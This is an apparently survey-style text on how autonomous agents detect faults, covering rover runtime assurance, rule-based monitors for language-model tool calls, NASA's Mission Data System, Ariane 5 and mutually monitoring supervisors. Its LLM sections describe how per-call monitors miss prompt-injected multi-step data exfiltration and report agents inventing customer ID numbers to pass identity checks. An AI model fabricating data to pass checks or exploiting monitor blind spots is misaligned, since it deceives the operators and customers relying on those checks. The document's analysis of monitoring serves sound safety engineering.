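This works only if the figures for the trusted controller are right. On loose sand the rover might brake at only 0.7 m/s², which would raise the correct switching distance to 4.7 metres. A layer still set to 3.6 metres could let the rover hit the boulder at about 1.2 m/s, even though the switching logic and the brakes worked as designed. Designers therefore have to use the worst braking they expect, which makes the layer intervene earlier than necessary on firm ground.

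Engineers now use the term runtime assurance for the wider family of designs that guard an untrusted controller in this way. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to install in 2014, applies a similar rule to a human pilot. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, and takes over at the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. It acts this late to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying. Other designs leave the untrusted controller in charge but change its commands by the smallest amount that keeps the system inside the region.

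A Simplex layer has no remedy for an agent that stays safe but makes no progress. The dithering planner stays inside the recovery region while the rover stands still with a full battery. A navigator that drives in harmless circles also stays inside it until too little daylight remains for the drive home. The architecture also needs a fallback that works. A rover can brake, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a customer's record usually has no equivalent.

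### Rules between a language model and its tools

In an agent built on a language model, the model usually serves as the planner and acts by calling tools, which are functions that run code, change a database or move a robot arm. The agent can affect the world only through these calls, so a monitor can examine each one before it takes effect. The request checker in the LAAS-CNRS robots occupied much the same position.

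*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing the rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the rule applies when the agent is about to transfer money (the trigger). If the recipient is not a family member (the check), the agent must ask the user before going on (the enforcement). A rule can also stop the agent, run a substitute action, or make the model reconsider.

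Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on household robots, self-driving software and agents that write and run code. The robots received hazardous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it over a laptop. Without the rules, they carried out between 15 and 79 per cent of these instructions in nine of the ten hazard categories, and with the rules they carried out none. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent with the rules. The rules also prevented the violations in all eight driving scenarios. Evaluating a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

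For the code-writing agents, Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe programs. Given 750 risky instructions, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged none of the 58 attempts in two categories, where the code turned out not to contain the hazard. Without those attempts, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91 per cent. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

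People wrote these rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results apply to hazards somebody had already thought of. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did less well. They caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. Some protected only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples, and one banned pouring altogether, which would also stop the robot from watering a houseplant. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, notes that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete. It recommends testing the rules on scenarios written by independent people.

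A rule that checks one call at a time can also miss harm that arises from several calls together. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studies cases in which an instruction hidden in an email or web page leads the agent through a series of individually ordinary steps. Reading a private file is normal, and so is sending a message, but sending the file's contents to a stranger is not. To catch this, the monitor needs a trustworthy record of past calls and of where each piece of data came from. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates runtime monitors such as AgentSpec as the best available combination of practicality and proven benefit, but finds that their guarantees cover only one step or a short stretch of the task.

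After a monitor blocks a call, the agent still has a task to finish. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed. The study covered 2,970 runs of two small open models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop under written policies. In one design, a verifier checked every action against the policy rules before it took effect, which stopped up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks without breaking a rule. In runs with at least one blocked action, they finished the task 21 per cent of the time at best, and almost never in the complex shop tasks. Checking also doubled or nearly tripled the text the models processed.

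These results show that this particular arrangement worked badly, but they don't show that rule enforcement fails in general. The verifier was the same language model as the planner with different instructions, so it could share the planner's misunderstandings. After three failed attempts at a step, the system let the last proposal through even if the verifier still rejected it. In many of the violations, the model invented a customer's identification number to pass the identity check. A verifier would catch these invented numbers if it traced each number back to something the customer typed or a record the agent retrieved, rather than checking only its format.

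Blocking an action can help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies short checks, written in ordinary code, of a call's inputs and the state of the database. These checks raised both task success and safety in a case where the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible.

*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) tries to keep the agent from getting stranded by checking its whole plan before the first tool call. The language model writes the plan as a graph of stages, with a condition on each transition. An automated verifier then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the policy. In the paper's airline example, the agent may cancel a reservation only within 24 hours of booking and only after confirming that the passenger has not flown any part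 of it. The verifier rejects a plan that checks the 24-hour limit but not whether any flights have been taken.

The model may still depart from a verified plan, and sometimes the verifier cannot approve every part of a plan. So Soteria also has a monitor that compares each proposed call with the rules and all previous calls. When it blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps of its plan and can look for another way to continue.

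On 207 tasks with four different models, Soteria's agents broke none of the formal rules, while the other methods reached at most 93 per cent compliance. Soteria's agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks, on average, as agents under the best alternative. This higher success rate is better evidence than the perfect compliance that checking the whole plan helps, because the monitor blocks any call that would break the rules used to measure compliance. Soteria also requires manual work, since people had to check clause by clause that the formal rules covered the written policy.

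The rover's check for plans that end after dusk is of this type, because it examines the complete plan before the executive starts it.

### Advantages and objections

The main argument for a separate layer is that it can be right when the planner is wrong. This is less likely the more the two share. A brake controller with its own rangefinder is largely independent of the navigator, but a verifier that runs on the planner's language model is open to common-cause failure, in which a single error makes both fail. Hand-written rules fall in between, because they do not use the model's reasoning but may rely on facts it supplies.

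A layer above the components can also combine evidence from them, as Livingstone did with the false sensor reading and Soteria does with the steps of a plan.

Supporters of Simplex also argue that engineers cannot completely verify a large planner or a language model, but may be able to verify a brake controller and a switching rule. This is the best reason to build the layer in a safety-critical agent. Engineers can easily underestimate the size of the trusted core, though. It includes the sensor that measures the distance to the boulder, the program that interprets its signal, the figure for braking on sand and the mechanism that disconnects the navigator. If the navigator supplies the distance, its unverified code becomes part of the trusted core.

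Critics object that a separate layer detects faults late, because an error has to spread beyond the component before the layer can detect it. Runtime assurance accounts for this delay in its switching rule, as with the 3.6 metres. This leaves the rover less space to work in, but usually enough. A check before each tool call is early enough to prevent that call's effects, but the agent may already have made calls that it cannot undo. The objection is strongest for fast faults such as the short circuit in the rover's arm.

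The layer also has little access to what happens inside a component. Kennedy's meta-level addresses this by reading the object level's log, but such a monitor needs a model of how the component normally works, and engineers have to update that model whenever they change the component. Defenders of Simplex reply that their layer doesn't need this access because it checks only where the system is heading. That is a good answer for collisions and empty batteries, where a few measurable quantities show the danger, but a poor one for the invented customer number, which looks like any other unless someone checks where it came from.

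Finally, the whole agent may depend on the monitoring layer. If the layer fails silently, the agent continues without protection, and if it blocks every action, the agent can do nothing. Kennedy's main criticism of a single meta-level is that it cannot independently monitor its own operation. In *Scalable Supervisory Architecture for Autonomous Race Cars*, Demeter, Bogdán and colleagues (2024) defend a central supervisor against part of this criticism. Their supervisor runs several complete driving programs in parallel and chooses between their commands. All the programs can use one shared module that estimates the car's position, which looks like a single point of failure. Demeter and colleagues reply that designers can give some programs other inputs and build redundancy into the shared module.

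That reply deals with the shared data but not with the decision logic, which alone chooses the command that reaches the steering and pedals. The logic also relies in part on each driving program's estimate of how likely its own output is to be correct, so a high estimate for a wrong output could mislead it. The car's successful entries in two competitions show that the supervisor works in normal racing, but they did not test what happens when it fails. A Simplex designer can reduce this risk by making the trusted controller the default, so that the complex one has control only while the decision logic keeps sending permission. The rover then brakes if the logic crashes, but it has no protection if the logic keeps sending permission when it should not.

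## Building fault detection into every component

An agent whose components each check their own work does not depend on a single monitoring layer to detect faults. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tried to design spacecraft software on this principle in the Mission Data System (MDS), which it began in 1998. According to JPL's *Mission Data System*, one reason was that engineers' usual methods were weak at reasoning about fault protection, even though it greatly affects how a spacecraft is built, tested and operated. The MDS team decided to handle fault protection and normal control in a single framework.

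### Goals that a component can check

MDS keeps a state variable for every physical condition that matters. On the rover, these would include its position, the mode of the drill and the charge in the battery. JPL's *MDS Architecture* describes a state variable as a timeline that holds the software's estimates of the condition and the operators' intentions for it. An estimator computes the estimates from measurements, commands already sent and other state variables. A controller compares the estimate with the intention and issues commands to make the condition match the intention.

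Many control programs mix estimating the system's state with controlling it. MDS separates the two so that designers have to make the software's state estimates and their uncertainty explicit, as Barrett, Knight and colleagues (2004) explain in *Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System*. Operators can then look up the logged estimates when something puzzling happens.

The intentions are expressed as goals, which are constraints on a state variable over an interval of time, such as "keep the transmitter between 10 and 20 °C from 12:00 to 12:10". A goal stays in force for its whole interval, so the software can check at any moment whether the state still satisfies it, whereas a command such as "switch on the heater" is over once the heater has received it. A goal can also describe something to avoid, such as letting the battery fall below a reserve. Estimators have goals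 too, which set how good their estimates must be.

The same goal is therefore used for both normal control and fault protection. When the transmitter cools to 11 degrees on a cold night, the controller turns on the heater. If the heater has failed and the temperature falls below 10, the goal is no longer met, and a monitor attached to it detects this. The monitor doesn't need a rule about heater failures because it responds to anything that leaves the transmitter too cold.

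### What happens when a goal fails

Barrett and colleagues trace one such failure through the software. An operator asks a spacecraft to transmit data for ten minutes, starting 6,000 seconds after a reference time. The transmitter works only when warm, so the planner adds supporting goals to warm it up, keep it warm and have the heater on. Warming takes at least 100 seconds and may take up to 900, so it must start between 5,100 and 5,900 seconds after the reference time.

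Each goal keeps a link to the goal it supports, all the way up to the operator's request. When a goal fails, its monitor can start any response that the programmers have supplied. There is also a standard list, which runs from mild to drastic:

1. Delay the failed goal and the goals that support it.
2. Delay the goal that it supports, then the one above that, and so on.
3. Find another way to achieve the failed goal.
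4. Find another way to achieve the goal that it supports, again moving upwards.
5. Drop the operator's request that led to the failed goal.
6. Drop all requests and enter a safe state.

If the heater switches itself off at 5,400 seconds, the "heater on" goal fails. The software cannot delay that goal alone, since it has to coincide with warming up. But it can start the whole warm-up later, switch the heater on again, and still begin the transmission on time. If the heater switches off at 5,910 seconds, a delay cannot help because only 90 seconds remain and warming takes at least 100. The planner has only one transmission method, so it must drop the request or enter a safe state. Barrett and colleagues then add a second method, a slow emergency transmission that works cold. With this method, the mission loses some bandwidth after the same fault, but the data still gets through.

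So the component closest to the fault detects it, and the planner gets involved because the failed goal is part of its plan.

### The aged cell again

Suppose engineers had built the rover on MDS, with a goal that the battery hold at least 10 watt-hours until the rover is home. While the rover drills its fourth sample, the battery voltage falls further than it should. The power manager's estimator lowers its estimate of the battery's capacity from 600 watt-hours to 480, and its estimate of the charge from 300 watt-hours to 180, give or take 10.

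The monitor detects no fault, because the goal requires 10 watt-hours and the battery has about 180. The rover spends 80 watt-hours on the fifth sample and starts home with 100, but the drive needs 160. Although the monitor works correctly, the goal doesn't fail until the charge reaches 10 watt-hours, when the rover has used 90 on the drive and is stranded.

Early versions of MDS had this weakness. They could respond to a violated goal only after the fact, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2012). It describes a later addition that keeps re-checking the rest of the plan during execution. Its developers applied this to a lunar rover driven by astronauts, to make sure the planned driving would never run the battery too low. On the survey rover, the projection would be 180 − 80 − 160 = −60 watt-hours, and the alarm would go off before the rover left for the fifth rock.

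The software then has to decide what to give up. This is hard because the failed goal concerns the battery, and both the fifth sample and the drive home draw on it. Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a heater and a transmitter together leave too little spare power. The monitor on the power margin detects the shortage but has no direct link to the goals that use the power. They say the easiest and safest response is to drop every request and enter a safe state. The rover would then spend the night in the field with four samples aboard and enough charge to get home.

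A designer can avoid that by giving the fifth sample its own supporting goal, which requires at least 250 watt-hours when the rover sets off, to cover the sample, the drive and the reserve. The new estimate of 180 watt-hours violates this goal immediately. Because the goal is linked directly to the fifth sample, the software drops that request, and the rover drives home and arrives with between 10 and 30 watt-hours. This works only if the operator sent the fifth sample as a separate request. If "five samples and back by dusk" were one request, the software would drop the return along with the sample.

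These checks depend on an estimator that allows for a change in the battery's capacity. MDS components share models of the hardware, so the planner and the controllers use the same figures. If the shared model fixes the capacity at 600 and the real capacity changes, they all use the same wrong figure. The reserve goal, the projection and the supporting goal may then all pass despite the error, which is a common-cause failure.

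### The case for building it in

Robert Rasmussen, one of the engineers behind MDS, makes the main argument for this design in *Goal-Based Fault Tolerance for Space Systems Using the Mission Data System* (2001). He argues that the older approach to fault tolerance fails in uncertain environments. In that approach, the spacecraft follows a timed list of commands, and a special mechanism handles faults as rare interruptions. On the surface of a planet, surprises are routine. Barrett and colleagues point out that the time and energy a Mars rover needs for a drive can't be predicted exactly, because no one can tell how loose the ground is until the rover has driven over it. A rover would hardly move if a fault response stopped it at every departure from the plan.

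Rasmussen concludes that fault tolerance must be intrinsic to how the spacecraft operates, and that the software should determine its actions from what the operators want and the current conditions. NASA Tech Briefs' *Goal-Based Fault Tolerance for Spacecraft Systems* (2002) states the underlying premise that faults and other unpredictable conditions can arise at any time.

This is a good argument for having normal control handle more problems. Soft sand and a dragging wheel both slow the rover and use extra energy, and a controller that monitors progress can respond before anyone knows which is the cause. It is a weaker argument against a separate layer. Frequent problems call for frequent checks, but that doesn't mean the checks should all rely on the components' own estimates. A fault that corrupts an estimate may be rare, but checking against that estimate won't reveal it.

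Fesq (2011), in *The Development of NASA's Fault Management Handbook*, says that projects often do not address faults until the normal design is fairly stable, and that fault management then becomes "after-the-fact patchwork". She says the lack of discipline has contributed to major cost and schedule overruns. NASA had studied overruns and delays on five missions before it held the workshop described in *NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop Results*.

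Fesq's complaint is about when engineers work on fault detection, and they can do that work early or late with either design. They could plan a separate layer from the first day, or hurriedly add checks to finished components. Building detection into each component forces them to think about faults early only if no component counts as complete without its checks.

### How far MDS got

For a few years, MDS was slated to fly on a Mars mission. JPL's *Publications*, an annotated list of papers on the project, includes a 2003 paper that names a planned Mars lander as the first application of MDS, and a 2004 paper that says the Mars Science Laboratory planned to adopt it. Barrett and colleagues also reported in 2004 that MDS was already driving a rover around JPL's outdoor test ground, and they were preparing it for a rover due to reach Mars in 2010.

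The mission's rover, Curiosity, landed in 2012 without it. A survey of eight NASA projects by Savarino, Fitz and colleagues found that all of them, including Curiosity, used fixed rules to handle faults. In an account published by NASA (2013), a member of the Curiosity project says the project inherited several key aspects of its architecture from the earlier Mars Exploration Rovers.

Neither account explains why the project changed course. Ingham (2006), a JPL engineer who worked on MDS, raised some likely reasons in his talk *Goal-based Operations*. He asked how anyone could assure the reliability of such software, and whether the new approach could use the tools that operators already had. He also described a cultural obstacle, in the words of an imagined project manager: "If it hasn't flown before, I don't want to fly it". To overcome this, he proposed flying the software first on technology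 test missions, or on spacecraft that had finished their main work. Ingham was discussing goal-based operation in general, so his list is only circumstantial evidence about Curiosity.

The work continued on a smaller scale. In 2008, JPL demonstrated an MDS-style control system on a prototype antenna array, including local and system-wide fault recovery. A 2011 paper applied goal-based control to energy management in a vehicle for astronauts. The software was still in development in 2013, when NASA Tech Briefs published *Mission Data System Java Edition Version 7*.

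As a result, there is little evidence on how well MDS handles faults. Barrett and colleagues describe tests on Rocky7, a research rover, and in simulation. In the simplest test, the rover waited five seconds, turned 90 degrees, drove three metres and parked. They measured computing time, and in simulation no planning component took more than a third of a second in any round. These timings don't measure how many faults the system catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

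### A robot that lost its components

*Reflection and Reasoning Mechanisms for Failure Detection and Recovery*, by Scheutz and Kramer, reports a 2007 robot experiment that tested recovery. It used DIARC, an architecture for robots that work and talk with people. Every DIARC component regularly sends a "heartbeat" message to a registry, a component that keeps track of the others. If the heartbeats stop, the registry tries to restart the missing component, on another computer with the right devices if necessary. The components that depend on it also get a notification and can respond in their own way. For instance, if speech recognition fails, the motors can stop, because the robot would no longer understand an order to halt.

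In the experiment, a person guided the robot by voice through obstacles to a place with a good radio signal. Only the robot could measure the signal. Scheutz and Kramer caused three kinds of failure during the task:

| What they removed | How the robot recovered |
|---|---|
| The speech production program | Its registry restarted it |
| One of the two registries | The other registry restarted it |
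| Speech recognition, with a simulated failure of the audio device | Typed input took its place |

Across 15 runs of each condition and 15 runs without any failure, task completion time did not differ significantly (p = 0.91).

The third case is the most impressive, because a restart was impossible and the software had to find a different component to do the same job. But the result is limited. With 15 runs in each condition, a short delay could have gone unnoticed, and a brief loss of speech does no harm when the robot has nothing to say. Scheutz and Kramer note that losing the whole drive system in the middle of a manoeuvre would be more serious.

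The failures were also the easiest kind to detect, since a stopped program sends no heartbeats. A program that is producing wrong answers usually keeps sending them, as the rover's power manager would all afternoon while it supplied the wrong charge. DIARC is also only partly a built-in design. Each component provides its heartbeat and its own response, while the registry watches the components from outside and handles the rest.

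### When a language model checks its own plan

An agent built on a language model can check for faults with very little extra machinery, by having the model that wrote a plan reread it for mistakes. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, giving GPT-4 a hundred problems in which it had to stack blocks in a required order. GPT-4 solved 40 without any checking, 55 when it criticised and revised its own plans, and 88 when a conventional program checked them. Self-checking did worse than the program because GPT-4 approved 38 of its 45 wrong plans.

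Checking can even make answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems, with no hint about whether they were right. Its score fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review.

Those results describe the models of 2023. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Models often corrected it in the user's message but missed it in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so part of the problem was that models could find the error but needed a prompt to look for it.

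Training can supply that prompt. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a Chinese model for mathematical proofs, DeepSeek first trained a model to grade proofs and then rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work honestly. Using a lot of computation per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition for university students. Planning has improved too. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to block stacking with newer models and reported clear gains from self-criticism without an outside checker.

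Sah and colleagues got less encouraging results in 2026 with airline and shop agents in which the same model planned and verified. Those agents ran on small open models, which may explain some of the gap. A more basic difference is that a proof or a block-stacking problem contains everything needed to check the answer, while detecting an invented customer number or a wrong battery capacity requires outside evidence, such as a database record or a voltage reading.

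Self-checking can therefore catch errors in reasoning, such as a plan whose steps take longer than the day allows. However good the model becomes, the agent will still need measurements to catch errors in what it knows.

### What it costs

Built-in detection covers only the components whose developers have added it. In MDS, programmers write the monitor for each goal by hand, and the few simple movements in the Rocky7 test involved 54 state variables. DIARC needs every component to register and send heartbeats. A component bought from a supplier or inherited from an earlier mission may do none of this, and rebuilding it may cost more than adding an external monitor. Spacecraft projects reuse many components, which is probably one reason designs like MDS are hard to get onto spacecraft.

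Local responses can also work against each other. Suppose a wheel on the rover starts to drag. The navigator detects that progress is too slow and increases the motor power. The power manager detects that the motors are using too much power and reduces it. Each response makes sense for that component's goal, but they cancel each other out and the rover keeps moving slowly.

MDS partly solves this problem by merging all goals for the same state variable before carrying them out. A goal to keep the transmitter between 10 and 20 degrees is compatible with one to keep it between 0 and 50, but not with one to keep it between 0 and 5, so the scheduler rejects the second combination. The navigator's and power manager's goals for the motors would likewise have to be merged before the drive. This works only for responses that pass through the shared schedule, which a motor's own automatic cut-out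 does not.

A fault may also not belong to any single component, as with the clock mix-up that moved the rover's dusk to 19:00. An MDS engineer could write a goal for the arrival time, but that goal would check the whole plan rather than any one component.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The best-known case of a local response going wrong occurred on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, published its findings that July.

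Ariane 5 had two identical inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. One was active and the other was running as a backup. Both ran the same software, which came largely from the older Ariane 4 and included a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine had no purpose after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because on Ariane 4 this had made it easier to restart a countdown that stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this feature.

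The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit around 30 seconds after lift-off.

The software detected the error immediately. Its specification required the same response to every error of this type: report the failure, store the details and shut down the processor. The backup unit shut down first and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second, so the main computer could not switch to the backup when it tried. The active unit was by now sending diagnostic data about its failure. The main computer interpreted this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had never occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight,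 the air pressure began to tear off the boosters, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket and the four research satellites it was carrying.

The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such a conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and because they believed that these values had ample margin, which was true for Ariane 4.

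Critics of built-in detection see this as the result of components acting only on local information. Neither unit could detect that the alignment routine's result no longer mattered, or that the other unit was shutting down for the same reason.

Defenders reply that the response policy was at fault rather than the location of the check. The board's findings support them. The board concluded that the overflow alone did not cause the loss, and that the decision to stop the processor proved fatal. That policy assumed a random hardware fault, for which switching to a healthy twin makes sense, but switching does not help when both twins share a software fault. The board pointed out that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude, and it recommended that no sensor stop sending such data. Had the units done so, the rocket would probably have flown on, even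 with the same check in the same place. A separate monitoring layer that assumed hardware faults and shut down faulty units would also have destroyed the rocket.

The reply is right about the check, but the critics still have a point about the response. A unit should shut down if its processor is broken and its twin is working. But it cannot determine from its own evidence whether that is the case, so that evidence alone should not be enough for it to withdraw a function the whole vehicle needs. On the rover, the power manager can safely switch off the arm's heater whenever its readings look wrong, but it should need more than that to cut power to the main computer.

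## Having monitors check one another

A monitoring layer can keep running and still give permission when it should refuse. A designer could add a second monitor to check the first, but the second can fail too, so it needs a third, and so on without end. Kennedy calls this the homunculus problem, after the imagined little man inside the head who needs another little man inside his own.

A single top monitor cannot solve this problem by checking itself. According to Kennedy, it can fail because an attacker alters its detection code, something stops part of it from running, or its model of normal behaviour is wrong or incomplete. A wrong model is the hardest case, because the monitor would test the model against itself and find no error.

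Simplex designers avoid an endless series of monitors checking monitors by keeping the top monitor small enough for engineers to verify. This works when the monitor enforces a rule about braking distance. But a monitor that judges a planner's reasoning needs a large model of normal reasoning, and nobody can verify such a model completely.

*Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection* (Kennedy and Sloman, 2003) proposed turning the series into a loop. In the smallest version, two meta-levels watch each other as well as the object level, the part of the agent that deals with the outside world. Kennedy calls such a network closed because every meta-level is watched by at least one other. "Meta-level" then describes a role, since a component can be the monitor in one relationship and the monitored in another.

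The monitors have to run continuously and independently of one another. Kennedy considers an alternative in which the object level passes control to one monitor, which then passes it to the next. A fault in the object level could prevent the first handover and so disable every monitor above it.

A loop of two monitors still fails if both break at once, so Kennedy and Sloman avoid an endless series of monitors only by assuming that monitors will rarely fail together. The safety of this assumption depends on what the monitors have in common.

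### Two processors that watch each other

The simplest form of mutual monitoring needs no model of reasoning. *'Mutual Watch-dog Networking'* (Ammendola, Biagioni and colleagues, 2013) describes an example for supercomputers with tens of thousands of processors or more. Each node has a host processor, which runs the operating system, and a network processor, which connects the node to its neighbours. Each processor regularly writes a status record and marks it valid, and the other reads the record and marks it invalid. Each writes more often than the other reads, so a record still marked invalid at the next read means that its writer has stopped.

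The design also provides a way to report failures. If the network processor stops, the host reports this over a separate, slower network. If the host stops, the node loses access to that slower network, so the network processor passes the report to neighbouring nodes, which forward it. If both stop, the neighbours detect that the node has gone silent.

Ammendola and colleagues assume that the two processors in a node fail together far less often than either fails alone. They give no test results. They also exclude faults in which a component behaves arbitrarily or sends different false information to different neighbours. They send all reports to a "fault supervisor" that chooses the response, but leave its design open. The loop therefore covers only detection, and it is still unclear what would check the supervisor.

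### Learning what a healthy monitor looks like

Silence is easy to detect. To detect a monitor that is running but judging wrongly, another monitor needs a model of how it works when healthy. In Kennedy and Sloman's system, the monitors learned these models by observation, in three phases:

1. Both monitors observe the object level in a protected environment and build a model of its normal activity.
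2. The environment now permits attacks, but only on the object level. The monitors take turns. One detects and repairs the damage while the other records how it does this.
3. The system goes into operation with no restriction on attacks, and each monitor can now detect a failure in the other and repair it.

The middle phase lets a monitor's partner observe it dealing with a fault, which is necessary because a monitor does little worth recording while nothing goes wrong. The method assumes that a monitor's activity looks much the same whether it is repairing the object level or another monitor. Kennedy considers this reasonable because the monitors reuse the same code for both.

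The tests took place in a simple simulated world called Treasure. A vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and if the total falls below a minimum, the vehicle "dies". Its software consists of rules that each pair a condition with an action, such as turning when there is a ditch ahead. A monitor can read a list of recently fired rules, and its model is a set of typical firing patterns for different activities.

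Suppose that when the vehicle approaches a ditch, it normally fires a rule that reads the range sensor, then one that classifies the object as a ditch, then one that steers away. If the classifying rule stops firing, the pattern has a gap. The monitor concludes that a group of rules has failed only if there is a gap and the vehicle's situation also becomes unexpectedly worse. It then replaces the faulty component with a trusted backup copy.

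The experimenters injected faults into the vehicle's perception, so that it no longer detected a nearby ditch, and into the components that detect and recover from failures. Kennedy reports that the system replaced faulty components. Kennedy and Sloman report recovery from certain kinds of hostile code even when some of the self-monitoring components were also disabled. These results are good evidence that mutual repair can work, but Kennedy's account gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it provides little evidence of how reliable mutual repair is.

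Requiring two signs of trouble, unusual behavior and harm, should reduce false alarms, since an agent often does something unusual but harmless. However, it also delays the monitor's response until harm has begun. This delay is a particular problem when the faulty component is another monitor. A broken monitor does no visible harm until something else breaks, so a designer who applied the same test to monitors could leave a broken one in place until the agent needed it.

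Repair from a copy removes damage that affects only one copy, such as hostile code, but it doesn't fix mistakes in the original design, because the backup contains them too. Ariane 5's second inertial unit failed for this reason, since it ran the same software as the first. A fresh copy of the rover's power manager would still assume a battery capacity of 600 watt-hours.

### When monitors disagree

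Kennedy describes a case in which one monitor reports an error at a step of the object level's reasoning, while the other reports that the step was fine and the first monitor is at fault. The first may also report that the second is at fault. Two monitors cannot settle this disagreement by majority vote.

One remedy is to let the first monitor that reaches a decision act on it and signal the others to wait. The others can evaluate the action only after it has made some progress, which should prevent the monitors from rapidly undoing each other's repairs. Kennedy concedes that slower oscillation can still occur. The rule also favours speed over accuracy, and if the fastest monitor contains hostile code, it may do serious damage before the others can respond.

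For hostile environments, Kennedy therefore suggests majority voting. She tested a version with three monitors, each watching the other two, so that two healthy monitors can outvote a faulty one. Voting then becomes part of each monitor's normal behaviour, which the others have to learn to recognise, so the monitors have to hold mock votes on one another during training. Kennedy reports that this worked in a restricted artificial environment, but describes it as a significant challenge for large real systems, where the monitors would have to train in parallel instead of taking turns.

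The number of relationships also grows quickly. Three monitors that all watch one another have six one-way relationships, and ten have ninety. Kennedy proposes keeping only the useful ones and letting the monitors vote to disable the rest. She also lists computing time and harm from mistaken interventions as drawbacks. She hopes the system's ability to correct its own monitors will outweigh them, but none of the experiments she describes measures whether it does.

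A more basic problem is that one monitor can usefully check another only if the two can reach different conclusions. Kennedy points out that if both use the same knowledge and methods, neither has a basis for rejecting the other's conclusions. She suggests that one could examine the rules that fired while the other examined how the contents of memory changed. This conflicts with the training method, which relies on the monitors working alike. Different monitors are more likely to catch each other's mistakes and less prone to common-cause failure, but they need more training than monitors that share code, which are easy to train on each other.

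### How much teammates need to watch

In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) investigated how much monitoring a team of agents needs when monitoring everything is impractical. They had built teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military training and teams of players for a simulated football competition, and both kept failing in unforeseen ways.

In one simulation run, a scout and two attackers were flying to a waypoint, where the attackers should have landed while the scout went ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor missed the waypoint, so that attacker flew on with the scout while the other landed. None of them raised an alarm, because each was acting correctly on its own information. People watching usually spotted such failures quickly, even without knowing the cause, because they could see the team was no longer acting together.

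Kaminka and Tambe gave the pilots a similar ability. Each pilot compares the team plan that it is following with the plans its teammates seem to be following, and treats a difference as a failure. Constant radio reports were impractical in a hostile environment, and in some of the failures the radio itself had broken down. The pilots therefore infer their teammates' plans from how they move, which often leaves more than one possibility:

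| Team plan | What the attackers do | What the scout does |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Fly |
| Wait at the waypoint | Land | Fly ahead |
| Halt on orders | Land | Land |
| Join the scout | Fly | Land |

An attacker that has landed may be waiting or may have received an order to halt. A flying scout may still be on the route or may have gone ahead.

Kaminka and Tambe judge a detection method by whether it is sound, meaning that it raises an alarm only when there is a real disagreement, and complete, meaning that it detects every such disagreement.

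A single monitor can be either sound or complete, depending on which explanation of its observations it chooses. It is sound if it chooses the most "coherent" explanation, meaning the one with the fewest different plans among the agents. When all the agents are following one plan, the monitor will choose an explanation in which they all agree, because one is always available, so it never raises a false alarm. It is complete if it chooses the least coherent explanation. When the agents disagree, the true explanation is available, and the monitor chooses one with at least as much disagreement, so it never misses a real disagreement.

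It cannot have both properties if it decides by coherence alone. Suppose an attacker is flying the route and sees the scout flying. The scout may be on the route too, or may have reached the waypoint and gone ahead. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a fixed rule gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

A more complex central method uses both explanations. There is certainly a failure if even the most coherent one contains a disagreement, and certainly none if even the least coherent one is free of disagreement. If only the least coherent one contains a disagreement, the monitor has to ask its teammates, which takes time and may be impossible. Without that check, the method is complete but unsound.

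### Why several simple observers did better

The simpler alternative is for every member of the team to watch and to assume agreement whenever there is doubt. Kaminka and Tambe prove that this method is both sound and complete under four conditions:

- All members carry out every team plan together, with no sub-teams following plans of their own.
- The possibilities that an observer considers for a teammate always include the plan the teammate is really following.
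- For any two team plans, at least one member, called a key agent, behaves in a visibly different way under each.
- Every member watches the key agents.

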